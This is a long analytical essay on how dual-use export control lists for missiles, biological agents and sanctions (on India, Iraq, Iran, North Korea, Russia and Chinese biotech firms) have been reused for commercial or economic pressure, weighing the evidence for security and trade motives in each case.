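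This was a bargain in which Russia got access to the launch market in exchange for its restraint. The access was a sensible inducement, because it gave Russian rocket engineers legitimate work, and selling launches to Western customers doesn't spread missile technology to India. The limits on that access show the commercial aim. The usual security worry about sending a satellite abroad is that foreign engineers will learn from it, but they learn no more from a satellite launched at 10% below the Western price than from one launched at 5% below. The quota also counted satellites of any nationality, whether or not they contained American technology.

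### Was the engine a missile risk?

The sanctions can be defended as genuine missile control. Under the regime's own list, the contract came close to the one export that members had agreed never to allow, because it covered complete rocket stages and the means of making them. India had also already used civilian rocket technology in a weapon when it tested Agni in 1989, a ballistic missile whose first stage came from an Indian satellite launcher. In *India should support US on rocket technology ban*, the Indian columnist Jain cited a warning by Gary Milhollin and Gerard White of the Wisconsin Project, an American non-proliferation group, that Soviet rocket deals could help make India an intercontinental missile threat.

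France took a similar line. In a press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, a French space agency official said that France would not give India any rocket technology, least of all cryogenic engines, unless India joined the regime. French companies could have competed for the contract, so the refusal to sell is evidence against the idea that the dispute was only about winning orders. But the report attributed the refusal to American pressure, so it is weaker evidence of what France itself thought about the danger.

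ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, replied that nobody anywhere used such an engine in a missile, according to another Sikh Heritage Education repost. Liquid hydrogen boils at about −253°C, so crews have to load it shortly before launch and cannot keep a rocket ready for months. Jain wrote that the engine took three months to prepare, and the Russian newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* gave 90 days. Those figures make more sense for a whole launch campaign than for fuelling alone, but even a few days of visible preparation would be a serious handicap for a military commander. The first American and Soviet intercontinental missiles burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, but both countries soon replaced them with missiles that they could keep fuelled.

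Rao was right about the engine, the item for which Boucher's argument was weakest. Guidance systems and solid-fuel motors are interchangeable between launchers and missiles, but a hydrogen engine mostly isn't. Some of the skills needed to make one, such as building pumps and working with light alloys, would carry over to missiles, but India could have learned those from less efficient engines too.

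The evidence doesn't establish that the sanctions were a favour to Western industry. The commercial motive for the quota is well documented in the agreement's text and in later testimony by American officials. The evidence for a commercial motive behind the sanctions is mainly the story of the rival bids, which are not mentioned in the statements of May 1992. The 1990 law is enough to explain the sanctions, because it followed the regime's list, which made no exception for hydrogen. American exporters also lost business because of the sanctions, which Rao said would affect about half of the electronic components that ISRO needed.

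Russia eventually compromised by selling India finished engines without the technology to make them, which fits either motive. With the technology, India could have built as many engines as it wanted, for missiles or commercial launches, but a few finished engines would only let it launch a few satellites.

### The quota and Iran

By 1999 the quota had risen to 16 launches and the price trigger had moved to 15%. American officials had also begun using the quota to limit missile proliferation. Early in 1998 they decided not to raise it further unless Russia did more to stop its companies helping Iran's missile programme. In July 1999 President Clinton allowed four more launches, after Russia passed a new export control law.

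Wilbur Trafton ran the Lockheed Martin business that sold launches on Proton, a Russian rocket. He told the subcommittee that his Russian partners had met the price rules and had not helped Iran, but that the U.S. government was using a trade agreement for a purpose it was never meant to serve. His business had not won a competitive Proton contract since October 1997, and he blamed customers' uncertainty about the quota. Holum answered that only the Russian government could police its whole space industry, and that costs to the industry got that government's attention when diplomatic protests did not. He also said the United States had told Russia in 1993 that the launch agreement depended on its conduct on missiles. The 1993 text ties quota increases to the state of the market and to compliance with the agreement itself, and contains no condition about missiles.

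In this case, officials reused a trade quota for security purposes. Russia wanted the quota raised, and officials kept it in place after its commercial purpose had largely gone. Holum and Walter Slocombe of the Defense Department both said the pressure had some effect on Russian policy, though they were defending it before a sceptical chairman. Much of the cost fell on Lockheed Martin, an American company in the industry the quota was supposed to protect.

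### India's own engine, and the drones

India decided to build a cryogenic engine itself. The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability* reported a budget of 3.35 billion rupees and a plan to test the stage by the end of 1998. Meanwhile, Russia agreed to sell India four engines, with an option on three more. India's new launcher first flew in April 2001 with a Russian engine. An Indian engine failed in flight in April 2010, and another succeeded in January 2014, about 15 years later than planned. India had already tested Agni-V, a solid-fuel missile with a range of over 5,000 km, in 2012. Withholding the engine technology probably delayed Indian satellite launches by years, but it did not stop India from building long-range missiles using solid fuel instead.

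India joined the regime in 2016, though membership does not entitle a country to technology from other members. By then the threshold had also become awkward for the United States, because large drones such as the Predator and Reaper can carry 500 kg for 300 km and so were in Category I along with ballistic missiles. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would no longer apply the strict presumption of denial to drones that fly slower than 800 km/h, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* defends the change, arguing that many drones meet the definition without posing the nuclear threat the regime was meant to address.

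The United States relaxed its policy twice more in 2025. In January the Biden administration told officials to consider exports of Category I items, including space launchers, to close partners case by case. The aim was to strengthen allies' defences and cooperation in space. In September the Trump administration said it would review sales of large drones more like sales of fighter aircraft.

The argument about drones is reasonable, since a slow aircraft is a poor way to deliver a nuclear warhead, but American manufacturers also stood to gain from the change. The United States made it by reinterpreting the rules on its own, without the consensus that members need to amend the list. It could have made a similar exception in 1992 for liquid-hydrogen engines, which had at least as strong a technical case, but the seller in that case was Russian.

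## Biological agent lists and trade in medical goods

Missile controls seldom affect ordinary trade because few civilian buyers want a rocket engine. Biological controls are harder to separate from ordinary trade, because vaccine factories and biological weapons plants use much of the same equipment, and hospital laboratories grow dangerous microbes every day to diagnose patients. Any list long enough to hinder a weapons programme will also cover some goods that doctors need, so whoever controls the list has some power over another country's health system.

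### Export lists and laboratory lists

Export lists for biology cover both agents and equipment. The Western lists come mainly from the Australia Group, the supplier group for chemical and biological materials. By its own account, the group first met in Brussels in June 1985, with 15 countries and the European Commission attending. They were then concerned about chemical weapons, which Iraq was using against Iran. Around 1990 they extended the controls to biology because dual-use materials had been reaching biological weapons programmes.

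NTI's *Australia Group (AG)* lists biological agents, animal and plant pathogens, and dual-use biological equipment among the Group's control categories. Members are expected to refuse a licence when they fear the buyer will use an item in a weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance*. In the United States, BIS puts the Group's items on the Commerce Control List and gives "CB", for chemical and biological weapons, as the reason for control.

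A laboratory list governs who may hold a biological agent inside the country. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the Select Agent Program, which keeps the main American list. The program grew out of a 1996 law that Congress passed after an Ohio man ordered dangerous bacteria by post. Congress tightened the rules after the anthrax letters of 2001. A laboratory that wants to keep a listed agent must register, put its staff through an FBI check and report any loss.

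There is no well-known case of officials using the Select Agent list to win a trade concession or punish a rival. The obligations fall on laboratories in the United States, so changing them has little effect on foreign governments. For some years BIS also controlled exports of select agents that the Australia Group had not listed, but its aim was to keep them out of weapons programmes. More often, foreign policy has influenced the select agent rules. Since 2001, US law has barred citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism from working with select agents unless they are permanent US residents.

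### Iraq's contracts on hold

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, with exceptions for food and medicine. From 1996, the oil-for-food programme let Iraq sell oil and spend much of the money, which the UN held, on civilian goods. The Council's sanctions committee had to approve most contracts, and any committee member could stop a contract by placing a hold on it, without giving a public reason.

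Also in 1996, the Council adopted Resolution 1051, which set up a system for monitoring dual-use exports to Iraq. UN weapons inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency would decide whether a vehicle or a piece of electrical equipment was a security threat. MERIP, a research organisation on the Middle East, argues that this should have taken the politics out of the process. But the monitoring list did not limit what officials could block, and the United States went on blocking supplies for farming, water treatment and electricity after the inspectors had judged them harmless.

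The value of blocked contracts eventually reached almost $5 billion, with the United States responsible for more than 80%, according to a news report archived by Global Policy Forum. Western diplomats attributed the increase partly to larger Iraqi orders, particularly for water and power plants. The United States delayed these contracts while it sought more detail about how Iraq would use the supplies.

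*Cool War*, Gordon's 2002 article in *Harper's Magazine*, also describes American holds in early 2001 on $280 million of medical supplies for Iraq, including infant vaccines, incubators and heart equipment. American officials worried that Iraq might misuse weakened organisms in the vaccines. European biological weapons specialists replied that this was impossible, and UN health agencies also objected. The United States lifted the holds in March 2001, after the *Washington Post* and Reuters reported on them. Gordon's list includes tetanus and diphtheria vaccines, which contain no live bacteria, so the stated reason did not apply to at least those two.

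Officials had good reason to use holds in general, and to be stricter than the paperwork required. Iraq had denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995. It had bought supplies for the programme as if they were for hospitals, and had passed off its main factory as an animal feed plant. UN weapons inspectors were absent from the country from December 1998 until November 2002, so they could review contracts but could not check how Iraq used the goods.

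Defenders of the sanctions also denied that the holds were the main cause of hardship. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, compared the provinces under Saddam Hussein with those the opposition held, and blamed Baghdad's leadership for the problems it found. The comparison is imperfect because UN agencies ran the relief programme in the opposition-held north, while the Iraqi government ran it elsewhere. But the institute was right to doubt the most shocking claims about deaths. Household surveys after 2003 did not find the enormous rise in child mortality that Iraqi figures had suggested.

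Suspicion of weapons use explains the holds on some equipment much better than the holds on vaccines. An official who believed that a vaccine could become a weapon would not have released it because of a newspaper story. A Times Higher Education review of Gordon's 2010 book *Invisible War* describes an American determination to keep out anything that might let the Iraqi economy function. The Congressional Research Service (2003) recorded the criticism that Washington meant to keep the sanctions in place indefinitely. If that was the aim, officials were using discretionary licensing to apply economic pressure. For most of the $5 billion, the evidence doesn't show which motive was behind the holds, and the same officials may well have had both.

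The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1409 on 14 May 2002, although Syria expressed strong reservations, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002). The resolution introduced a Goods Review List of about 300 pages. The US government's *Security Council Revises Iraqi Sanctions List* explained that the sanctions committee would still review items on the list, but UN officials alone would handle everything else. Under the new procedure, members could no longer put holds on goods that weren't on the list, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

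In this case a long, detailed list reduced the room for reuse, because it replaced a power to stop almost anything. Releases were slow at first. UN News' *Over $7 million in humanitarian contracts for Iraq approved* (2002) reported that the first batch of old holds released under the new procedure was 14 contracts worth $7.62 million, about 0.15% of the amount once on hold. The war began the following March, before the system had run for a year.

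### Medicine for Iran

UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea copied supplier-group lists directly. American sanctions on Iran also use a control list, to decide which medicines are exempt. In October 2012, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issued a general licence for medicine and basic medical supplies, which lets exporters sell them without applying for permission. The licence had to comply with the Trade Sanctions Reform and Export Enhancement Act of 2000, which protects sales of medicine and medical devices from sanctions unless the item appears on the munitions list or the dual-use control list.

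In a 2014 rule, OFAC made explicit that the general licence covers only goods classified as EAR99, the label for products that are subject to the Export Administration Regulations but have no entry on the Commerce Control List. A company that wants to supply a hospital in Tehran therefore has to check the Commerce list first. If its product has no entry, it can ship under the general licence. If there is an entry, the company has to apply for a specific licence and wait, even if the order is plainly medical. An ordinary painkiller can ship under the general licence, but some vaccines need a specific one because the Commerce list has an entry for vaccines against the agents it controls.

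OFAC's general licence for exporting medical devices to Iran at first covered only basic supplies. In December 2016, OFAC extended it to all EAR99 devices except those on a short list, which FDAnews' *Treasury Department Eases Sanctions on Medical Device Exports to Iran* describes as ranging from biocontainment chambers to air filters. OFAC's *List of Medical Devices Requiring Specific Authorization* (2017) also includes oxygen generators, some pumps and freeze-drying equipment. BIS had not given these goods their own entries on its control list, so the Treasury's rules for Iran were stricter than that list.

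Iran's weapons programmes were the reason for many of the sanctions, and OFAC can license a listed product if it is satisfied with the buyer, so it would be unfair to call this a disguised embargo on medicine. Banks that refused to handle payments for legal sales probably kept more medicine out of Iran than the list did.

The 2000 law's weakness is that it refers to the control list without fixing its contents. When BIS adds a medical product to the list, for whatever reason, the Iranian exemption shrinks automatically, and nobody at the Treasury has to consider the effect on patients. BIS draws the same line in its own rules, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), where one licence requirement for Iran exempts medicines and medical devices only if they are EAR99.

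### A duty or a trade barrier?

Countries whose imports are restricted by these lists can cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975. Two of its articles are in tension. Under Article III, members promise not to transfer biological weapons or the agents for them to anyone, or to help anyone make them. Under Article X, they promise the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and agree to apply the treaty without hampering one another's economic development.

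Many developing states, with Iran among the most vocal, have argued for decades that the Australia Group breaches Article X. The group's members agree on their lists in private and then apply them to countries that belong to the same treaty. The critics want export rules that all the treaty's members negotiate, and a way to challenge a refused export.

The Group's members reply that Article III obliges each of them to keep its exports out of weapons, and that they use common lists to do so. In the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, the Group's secretariat wrote that its activities "do not hinder legitimate trade" and that they give suppliers the confidence to sell. *Four Decades of the Australia Group*, from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, likewise describes the Group as a practical way to meet treaty obligations. India had long criticised clubs of suppliers but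 joined this one in 2018. Membership also had commercial attractions, because India's large drug industry exports to much of the world.

Much of the disagreement is about whether buyers should get the benefit of the doubt because their country has joined the Convention. The Group has the stronger case here, because the Convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme after helping to found it. But that doesn't mean the suppliers alone should decide whom to trust. A laboratory that is refused a fermenter has no neutral body to appeal to, and the country that refused it may be home to its competitors.

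Governments came closest to settling the matter between 1995 and 2001, when they negotiated a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty. Export controls were among the hardest subjects. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, partly because it thought the text would weaken those controls. In 2022 the treaty's members set up a single working group to cover both compliance and peaceful cooperation.

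Both sides make claims about trade with very little measurement behind them. Counts of refused licences don't help much because, as with encryption, exporters who expect a refusal don't apply. Growth in the biotechnology trade doesn't show that the controls are harmless, because trade might have grown faster without them. A fair test would compare sales of equipment just above a listed threshold with sales of similar equipment just below it, before and after the listing.

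### The 2025 control on laboratory instruments

On 16 January 2025 the United States went beyond the Australia Group's approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment* (2025) imposed licence requirements on high-parameter flow cytometers, which measure many characteristics of individual cells at once, and on a type of mass spectrometer for studying whole proteins. Applications for China face a presumption of denial. The rule doesn't apply to instruments that the Food and Drug Administration has cleared as medical devices, which protects most hospital use.

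BIS feared that hostile states would use the large, high-quality biological datasets these instruments produce to train AI systems for military purposes. It mentioned human performance enhancement, brain-machine interfaces, new materials and "possibly biological weapons". The reasons for control are national security, regional stability and anti-terrorism. BIS did not use CB, the label it gives to Australia Group items. So the rule is only marginally a biosecurity measure, although "biotechnology" in its title may suggest otherwise.

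That doesn't make it a measure to help American industry, since the companies that sell these instruments opposed it. In its *USCBC Comment on Biotechnology Export Controls* (2025), the US-China Business Council, a group of more than 270 American firms, asked BIS to suspend the rule. It pointed out that buyers use the instruments mostly for work such as cancer research and drug development, and asked for an exemption for hospitals and medical researchers.

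The council's best argument was about the threshold. A flow cytometer needs a licence if it has 26 or more detectors or channels, or if its maker designed it for spectral analysis. BIS did not explain why it chose 26. One Chinese firm was already advertising an instrument with 64 channels, and another had one with 38. Makers of mass spectrometers in Singapore, Britain and the European Union could also still sell to China without an American licence. If a Chinese military laboratory can buy a better instrument at home, the American limit mainly shifts sales to other makers. BIS could answer that quality matters as well as the number of channels, and the council did not compare the instruments' performance.

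There is little data on the cost. BIS expected about 1,170 more licence applications a year, taking about 580 hours in total, or half an hour each. That estimate leaves out lost sales, which are by far the larger cost when a licence is likely to be refused. The council reported that export controls had affected 43% of the companies in its member survey, and that 48% of those had lost sales to Chinese competitors, or about a fifth of all the companies surveyed. But the survey covered every kind of export control, and the respondents had an interest in looser rules.

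### The BIOSECURE Act

President Trump signed the BIOSECURE Act, the most recent American law with biosecurity in its name, on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, according to Baker McKenzie's *The BIOSECURE Act becomes law* (2026). The act bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", and from contracting with firms that use such a company's products in their federal work. It contains no list of agents and no technical threshold.

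The 2024 version of the bill, which failed, named five companies, including the gene-sequencing company BGI and the drug-research contractor WuXi AppTec. Ropes & Gray's *BIOSECURE Act Enacted* (2026) explains that Congress removed the names from the final Act. The Act covers a biotechnology company if it is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States, known as the 1260H list, or if the White House budget office designates it. Sidley's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) notes that two of the five companies were already on the Pentagon list, and that the deputy defence secretary had told Congress that a third should be added.

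Congress has copied the Pentagon's 1260H list into a rule about who may supply laboratories and drug makers. The list was meant to expose companies that help China modernise its armed forces, not to measure biological risk. A company listed by mistake can now lose business as well as suffer embarrassment.

The Pentagon added WuXi AppTec to the list in June 2026, and on 7 August a federal judge, James Boasberg, blocked the designation while WuXi's lawsuit continued. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026), a state-linked fund had 5.32% of its portfolio in WuXi shares, and the Pentagon appears to have mistaken this for ownership of 5.32% of WuXi. By the time the Pentagon took the company off the list in November, customers had cancelled contracts or moved work to competitors. Challenging a dual-use control list would have been much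 harder, because courts have little power to review export controls. The budget office could still designate WuXi itself, and its first list is due on 18 December 2026.

Security concerns about BGI go back several years. American lawmakers worry about its alleged ties to the Chinese government and its access to huge amounts of genetic data. BGI says that it is privately owned and has no access to Americans' genetic data. The industrial aim is just as visible in the measures around the Act. The Treasury proposed restrictions on investment in Chinese biotechnology in October 2026. In *New Biotech Investment Rules Help Stop CCP Takeover of Medicine Supply Chains* (2026), the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP praised them as a step towards medicines "researched, developed, and made in America". Bergeson's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent "Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist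 China"* (2026) describes a similar investment bill introduced that August. According to Owens and Bettelheim's *New scrutiny for China biotech deals* (2026), Western drug companies had put tens of billions of dollars into Chinese biotechnology firms, so there was substantial business to redirect.

At the end of October, the United States banned imports from BGI and two affiliates over alleged ties to forced labour in Xinjiang. WGAU's *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (2026) reports that BGI denied the allegation and that China's commerce ministry called the ban "political manipulation". All three companies were already on the Pentagon's list. Each accusation could be true, since a company can be both a military supplier and an abusive employer. But when the government keeps giving new reasons for restricting the same companies, it becomes harder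 to believe that any one of the risks explains the restrictions. The budget office's list will be a better test, because genetic data and military ties are a plausible reason to restrict BGI but would be a poor one for a company whose main distinction is that it makes drugs more cheaply than its American competitors.

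## Dual-use lists written into sanctions on North Korea, Iran and Russia

North Korea tested a nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and within five days the UN Security Council had agreed which goods no country could sell it. The Council could act that fast because *Resolution 1718* (2006) refers to lists that the supplier groups had already drawn up for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods.

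Until then, those lists had not been binding under international law. The Missile Technology Control Regime rested on promises its members made to each other, and countries outside it had no obligations under it. But the Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so all UN members had to comply. China, which has never joined the missile regime, now had a duty to keep everything on the regime's list out of North Korea. The rules also became stricter, because states had to block sales that a member of a supplier group could have licensed.

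The sanctions resolutions copy the export-control groups' lists by citing UN document numbers. Diplomats had circulated the lists as UN papers, S/2006/814 for nuclear goods and S/2006/815 for missiles, and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1718* (2006) on North Korea cites both. It gave the Council's sanctions committee 14 days to adjust the lists, taking account of another paper on chemical and biological goods. A revised chemical and biological list replaced that paper on 1 November, according to Security Council Report's *UN Sanctions Committee Documents*. *Resolution 1737* (2006), adopted against Iran that December, cites the same nuclear and missile papers and also forbids Iran to export the goods on them. The Council left out some equipment for light-water reactors, which are poorly suited to making bomb material. Russia was building one for Iran at Bushehr.

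The UN bans cited numbered copies of the supplier groups' lists. The groups revise their lists often, but a revision had no effect on the bans until the Council or its committee substituted a newer document, as the Council did for Iran in 2010. (The American exemption for medicine sold to Iran, by contrast, follows every change to the Commerce Control List.) Between updates, the UN's copy goes out of date, and a weapons programme can try to buy whatever the groups have added since. But if the resolutions had automatically adopted each revision, a few dozen governments meeting in private could have changed the legal duties of every country, including many that object to the groups.

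The Security Council gave the lists new legal force but kept their original aim, which was to stop the spread of certain weapons, and applied them to North Korea and Iran. The missile limit of 500 kg over 300 km tracks the same danger in the sanctions as in the original list. Resolution 1718 also bans the sale of luxury goods to North Korea, a measure aimed at the comfort of its rulers, but that ban is in a separate clause and isn't tied to any control list.

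### Iran's lists return

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the Security Council's Resolution 2231 lifted the earlier resolutions. Under its "snapback" provision, if a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief, so a veto would help restore them. Germany, France and the United Kingdom complained on 28 August 2025, according to Covington's *Reimposition of UN Mandated Sanctions Against Iran* (2025). On 19 September the resolution to continue the relief needed nine votes but received only four, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan, according to Crowell's *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran*.

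The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. According to the UN's official note, reproduced in AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025), six resolutions apply again "in the same manner as they applied before" July 2015. Taken literally, that also restores the nuclear and missile lists in force then, which the Council had adopted in 2010. Those lists lack fifteen years of revisions by the supplier groups, although governments can also apply their own newer lists.

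Enforcement is the bigger gap. Covington's lawyers hold that every UN member must now put the restored sanctions on Iran back into national law. Russia and China maintain that the three European governments had no right to trigger the sanctions' return, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation* (2025). The Security Council cannot force these two permanent members to apply a list that binds all states, and both are well placed to sell Iran what it needs.

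The EU went well beyond the UN lists. As Baker McKenzie's *Sanctions on Iran Reinstated Following Triggering of JCPOA Snapback by E3* describes, it restored bans on certain dual-use and nuclear goods, but also on equipment for shipbuilding, oil refining and petrochemicals, on steel and aluminium, and on enterprise resource planning software, which companies use to manage orders, stock and accounts. Britain at first restored only trade measures focused on the nuclear programme and promised to add others. Switzerland restored what the UN required, but not the extra EU measures it had previously copied. Unlike a centrifuge part, which can help make a bomb, a petrochemical plant earns money, and the EU had first banned equipment for such plants to push Iran into negotiating. Because the UN lists stayed separate, a government could adopt the weapons controls without the economic ones.

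### Russia, from control list to customs code

Russia can veto UN sanctions against itself, so the United States and its allies had to use their own lists after it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) took effect on 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. It required a licence for every item in seven of the ten categories of the Commerce Control List, covering electronics, computers, telecommunications and encryption, sensors, navigation, marine equipment and aerospace. The policy was to refuse applications, but officials would consider a few kinds case by case, such as those for flight safety or humanitarian needs.

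Exports to Russia of items under the more sensitive entries already needed licences, so the main change was to the less sensitive ones. The U.S. Commerce Department counted 58 entries that BIS controlled without any supplier group's agreement and that had not previously needed a licence for Russia, including some for microelectronics, avionics and aircraft parts. Many low-level entries of this kind list anti-terrorism as their only reason for control, which has little to do with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Performance thresholds also lost most of their effect for Russia, because a chip too slow for a strict entry usually falls into a looser entry in the same category, and both now needed a licence.

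The danger to Ukraine still mostly explains the controls on Russia. Russian missiles and drones use many ordinary commercial electronics that a threshold set for advanced chips would not stop. BIS wrote that it was mainly targeting the defence, aerospace and maritime sectors, though it also expected to "impair the country's key industrial sectors". The rule covered goods made abroad with American technology, but BIS exempted 32 countries, including all EU members, because they had committed to similar controls. The exemption resembles a bargain, but one related to the risk, since Washington was asking for the same restrictions on the same goods.

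The controls on Russia covered encryption items along with the telecommunications category. The encryption entries, left over from the 1990s, cover many phones, routers and laptops, because nearly all of them contain encryption. Officials now cared less about key length than about the buyer. Exporters could still use the licence exception for encryption products unless the customer was a Russian government body or state-owned company. BIS also extended to Russia an exception, previously reserved for Cuba, for consumer communications devices, so that individuals and independent organisations could still get them. The encryption entries were useful because they already described most of the networked equipment a modern government buys, and BIS gave no sign of worrying about Russian officials' ciphers.

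### From weapons to revenue

On 3 March 2022, a week after the first rule, the stated aim changed from addressing the risk that the control list was written for to applying economic pressure. *Expansion of Sanctions Against the Russian Industry Sector* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added oil-refining equipment, such as catalytic crackers and hydrogen purification units. BIS justified the addition by Russia's revenue rather than its military's use of fuel. It explained that petrol sales were a major source of Russian revenue, and that without the equipment Russia would have less money for its military.

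The refinery rule was not entirely new. In August 2014, after Russia occupied Crimea, BIS required licences for drilling goods bound for deepwater, Arctic or shale projects, which would have taken years to yield any oil. But those rules applied only if an exporter knew that the goods would go to such a project or couldn't rule it out, whereas the refinery rule applied regardless of what the exporter knew.

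BIS identified the refinery goods by their codes in the Harmonized System, the international catalogue that customs officers use to classify goods for tariffs and statistics. These codes identify types of product and don't include performance thresholds. BIS was borrowing from customs rules to write export controls, whereas the drafters of the 2026 chip tariff later borrowed from export controls to write a tariff.

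Controls on luxury goods, including spirits, tobacco, clothing, jewellery, vehicles and antiques, followed on 11 March. In the U.S. Commerce Department's *Commerce Restricts the Export of Luxury Goods to Russia and Belarus*, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that the rule "takes away another source of comfort" from President Putin and his associates. Another official said that such controls had previously applied only to North Korea. BIS thus took the category from one sanctions programme to another, without any claim that goods such as jewellery had a military use.

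The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Increases Restrictions on U.S. Exports to Russian Industrial and Commercial Sectors* (2022) announced restrictions that May on goods under 205 more customs codes, "from wood products to construction machinery". All of them were EAR99 goods, meaning they were not on the control list. International Trade Insights' *BIS Expands List of Items Subject to EAR Russia Industry Sector Sanctions* (2022) explains that the code is only a guide for exporters, and that the written description beside it determines what needs a licence.

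In May 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the remaining 1,224 codes in the three chapters covering machinery, electrical equipment and instruments, according to BakerHostetler's *Current State of BIS Export Controls* (2023). It added another 522 in June 2024, completing 18 more chapters. *United States Expands Sanctions and Export Controls on Russia* (2024) lists salt and cement, ores, fuels, and iron and steel among the chapters affected. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024) that it intended to "expand the economic impact of controls" and had looked for areas where American trade still benefited Russia.

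BIS also controlled whole tariff chapters to make enforcement easier, since a dishonest exporter can relabel goods if one code needs a licence and a similar code doesn't. That is a good reason to cover all electrical equipment, because a chip Russia wants could be shipped under a harmless description, but it is a poor reason to cover salt. The same rule restricted enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which the EU had earlier banned for Iran, and ten riot control agents, because Russia had been using such agents against Ukrainian troops in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

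BIS expected about 2,400 extra licence applications a year from its February 2022 rule, but only five from the 522 codes it added in 2024. This was partly because little trade was left to license. By official US figures, goods exports to Russia had fallen from about $6.4 billion in 2021 to roughly half a billion in 2024. But with so few applications expected, the licence requirement for those 522 kinds of goods is in practice an embargo.

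### Europe's annexes and the fifty priority goods

The EU restricts dual-use exports to Russia through Regulation 833/2014, which the Council of the EU adopted in July 2014 and has amended many times. It bans the export of everything on the EU's ordinary dual-use list. A separate annex covers goods, mostly below the dual-use thresholds, that might contribute to Russia's military and technological enhancement or to the development of its defence and security sector. "Military" links the category to weapons, but "technological enhancement" could describe almost any modern machine, and because of the word "might", very little proof is needed.

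Separate annexes cover luxury goods and goods that could strengthen Russian industry. European policy was changing in the same way as American policy, but European officials gave each aim its own annex, which makes it easier for an exporter or a court to see which argument supports a ban.

The Common High Priority List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) developed with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, covers the goods these allies consider most dangerous. The European Commission's *List of common high priority items* (2024) describes them as goods used in Russian military systems found on the battlefield, or critical to making or using those systems. BIS published 38 customs codes in July 2023 and later added seven, including bearings for heavy vehicles. The list now has 50 codes in four tiers. Tier 1 of the BIS *Common High Priority List* consists of integrated circuits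 that are critical to precision-guided weapons and that Russia doesn't make itself.

BIS added 1,951 codes in May 2022, May 2023 and June 2024, or 39 for each of the 50 codes on the priority list, which officials chose as the goods that mattered most to Russian weapons. This comparison makes the weapons rationale look weaker than it is, because plain steel can matter to a shell factory without ranking among the top 50 goods. The UK government also warns in its *Russia sanctions common high priority items list* (2023) that the list doesn't represent the extent of British trade sanctions.

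### What the controls did to Russian supplies

Russian buyers turned to intermediaries. British officials translated the priority list into Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh, Uzbek, Turkish and Mandarin, presumably for traders in countries the goods passed through. The Kyiv School of Economics, in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (2024), estimated that Russia's imports of priority goods in the first ten months of 2023 were worth only about a tenth less than before the controls. Much of the trade went through China and Hong Kong.

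That figure understates the effect, because Russia was paying more for each item. Economists at the Bank of Finland estimated that Chinese exporters' prices for controlled goods sold to Russia rose by nearly 90% between 2021 and 2024, against about 10% for sales to other countries. If imports are down a tenth in value and prices have nearly doubled, the quantity has roughly halved. The two estimates cover different periods and slightly different goods, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the controls work more like a heavy tax on Russian arms production than a blockade.

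Russia can evidently pay the mark-ups. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reported in November that a Geran-4 drone shot down in the Kyiv region contained American chips dated March 2026, so the chips took at most about eight months to get from factory to battlefield. One drone doesn't show how many such chips Russia obtains. The article also puts American fines over exports to Russia at $5.6 million for six firms since January 2025, a weak deterrent if the mark-ups are as large as the Finnish estimate.

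The effect of the restrictions on wood, salt or jewellery is much harder to judge, because they hit the Russian economy at the same time as the freezing of its reserves, a cap on oil prices and the departure of hundreds of Western companies.

### Industry as the military risk

Defenders of the long lists argue that in this war industrial capacity is itself the danger. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said when the agency announced its May 2022 codes that "a major military campaign is reliant on a strong industrial base". In a war of attrition, each side tries to replace shells, vehicles and drones faster than the other can destroy them. On this view, a crane that helps build a drone factory is part of the war effort, as is a press that can switch from car parts to armoured vehicles. European policy still rests on this argument. In autumn 2026 the EU listed almost 1,600 people and organisations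 in Russia's military-industrial complex, according to EEAS's *EU adopts its largest-ever package of sanctions listings*. On 25 November it restricted trade with 15 more Russian entities, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026).

The argument is sound for machinery, electronics and most of the steel, but it has no natural limit, since any business pays taxes and taxes pay soldiers. Applied fully, it would justify listing every good, and the list would no longer show which goods are dangerous. BIS did not go that far, and it kept exemptions for food and medicine. The argument also doesn't cover luxury goods, because a shortage of imported jewellery doesn't slow tank production.

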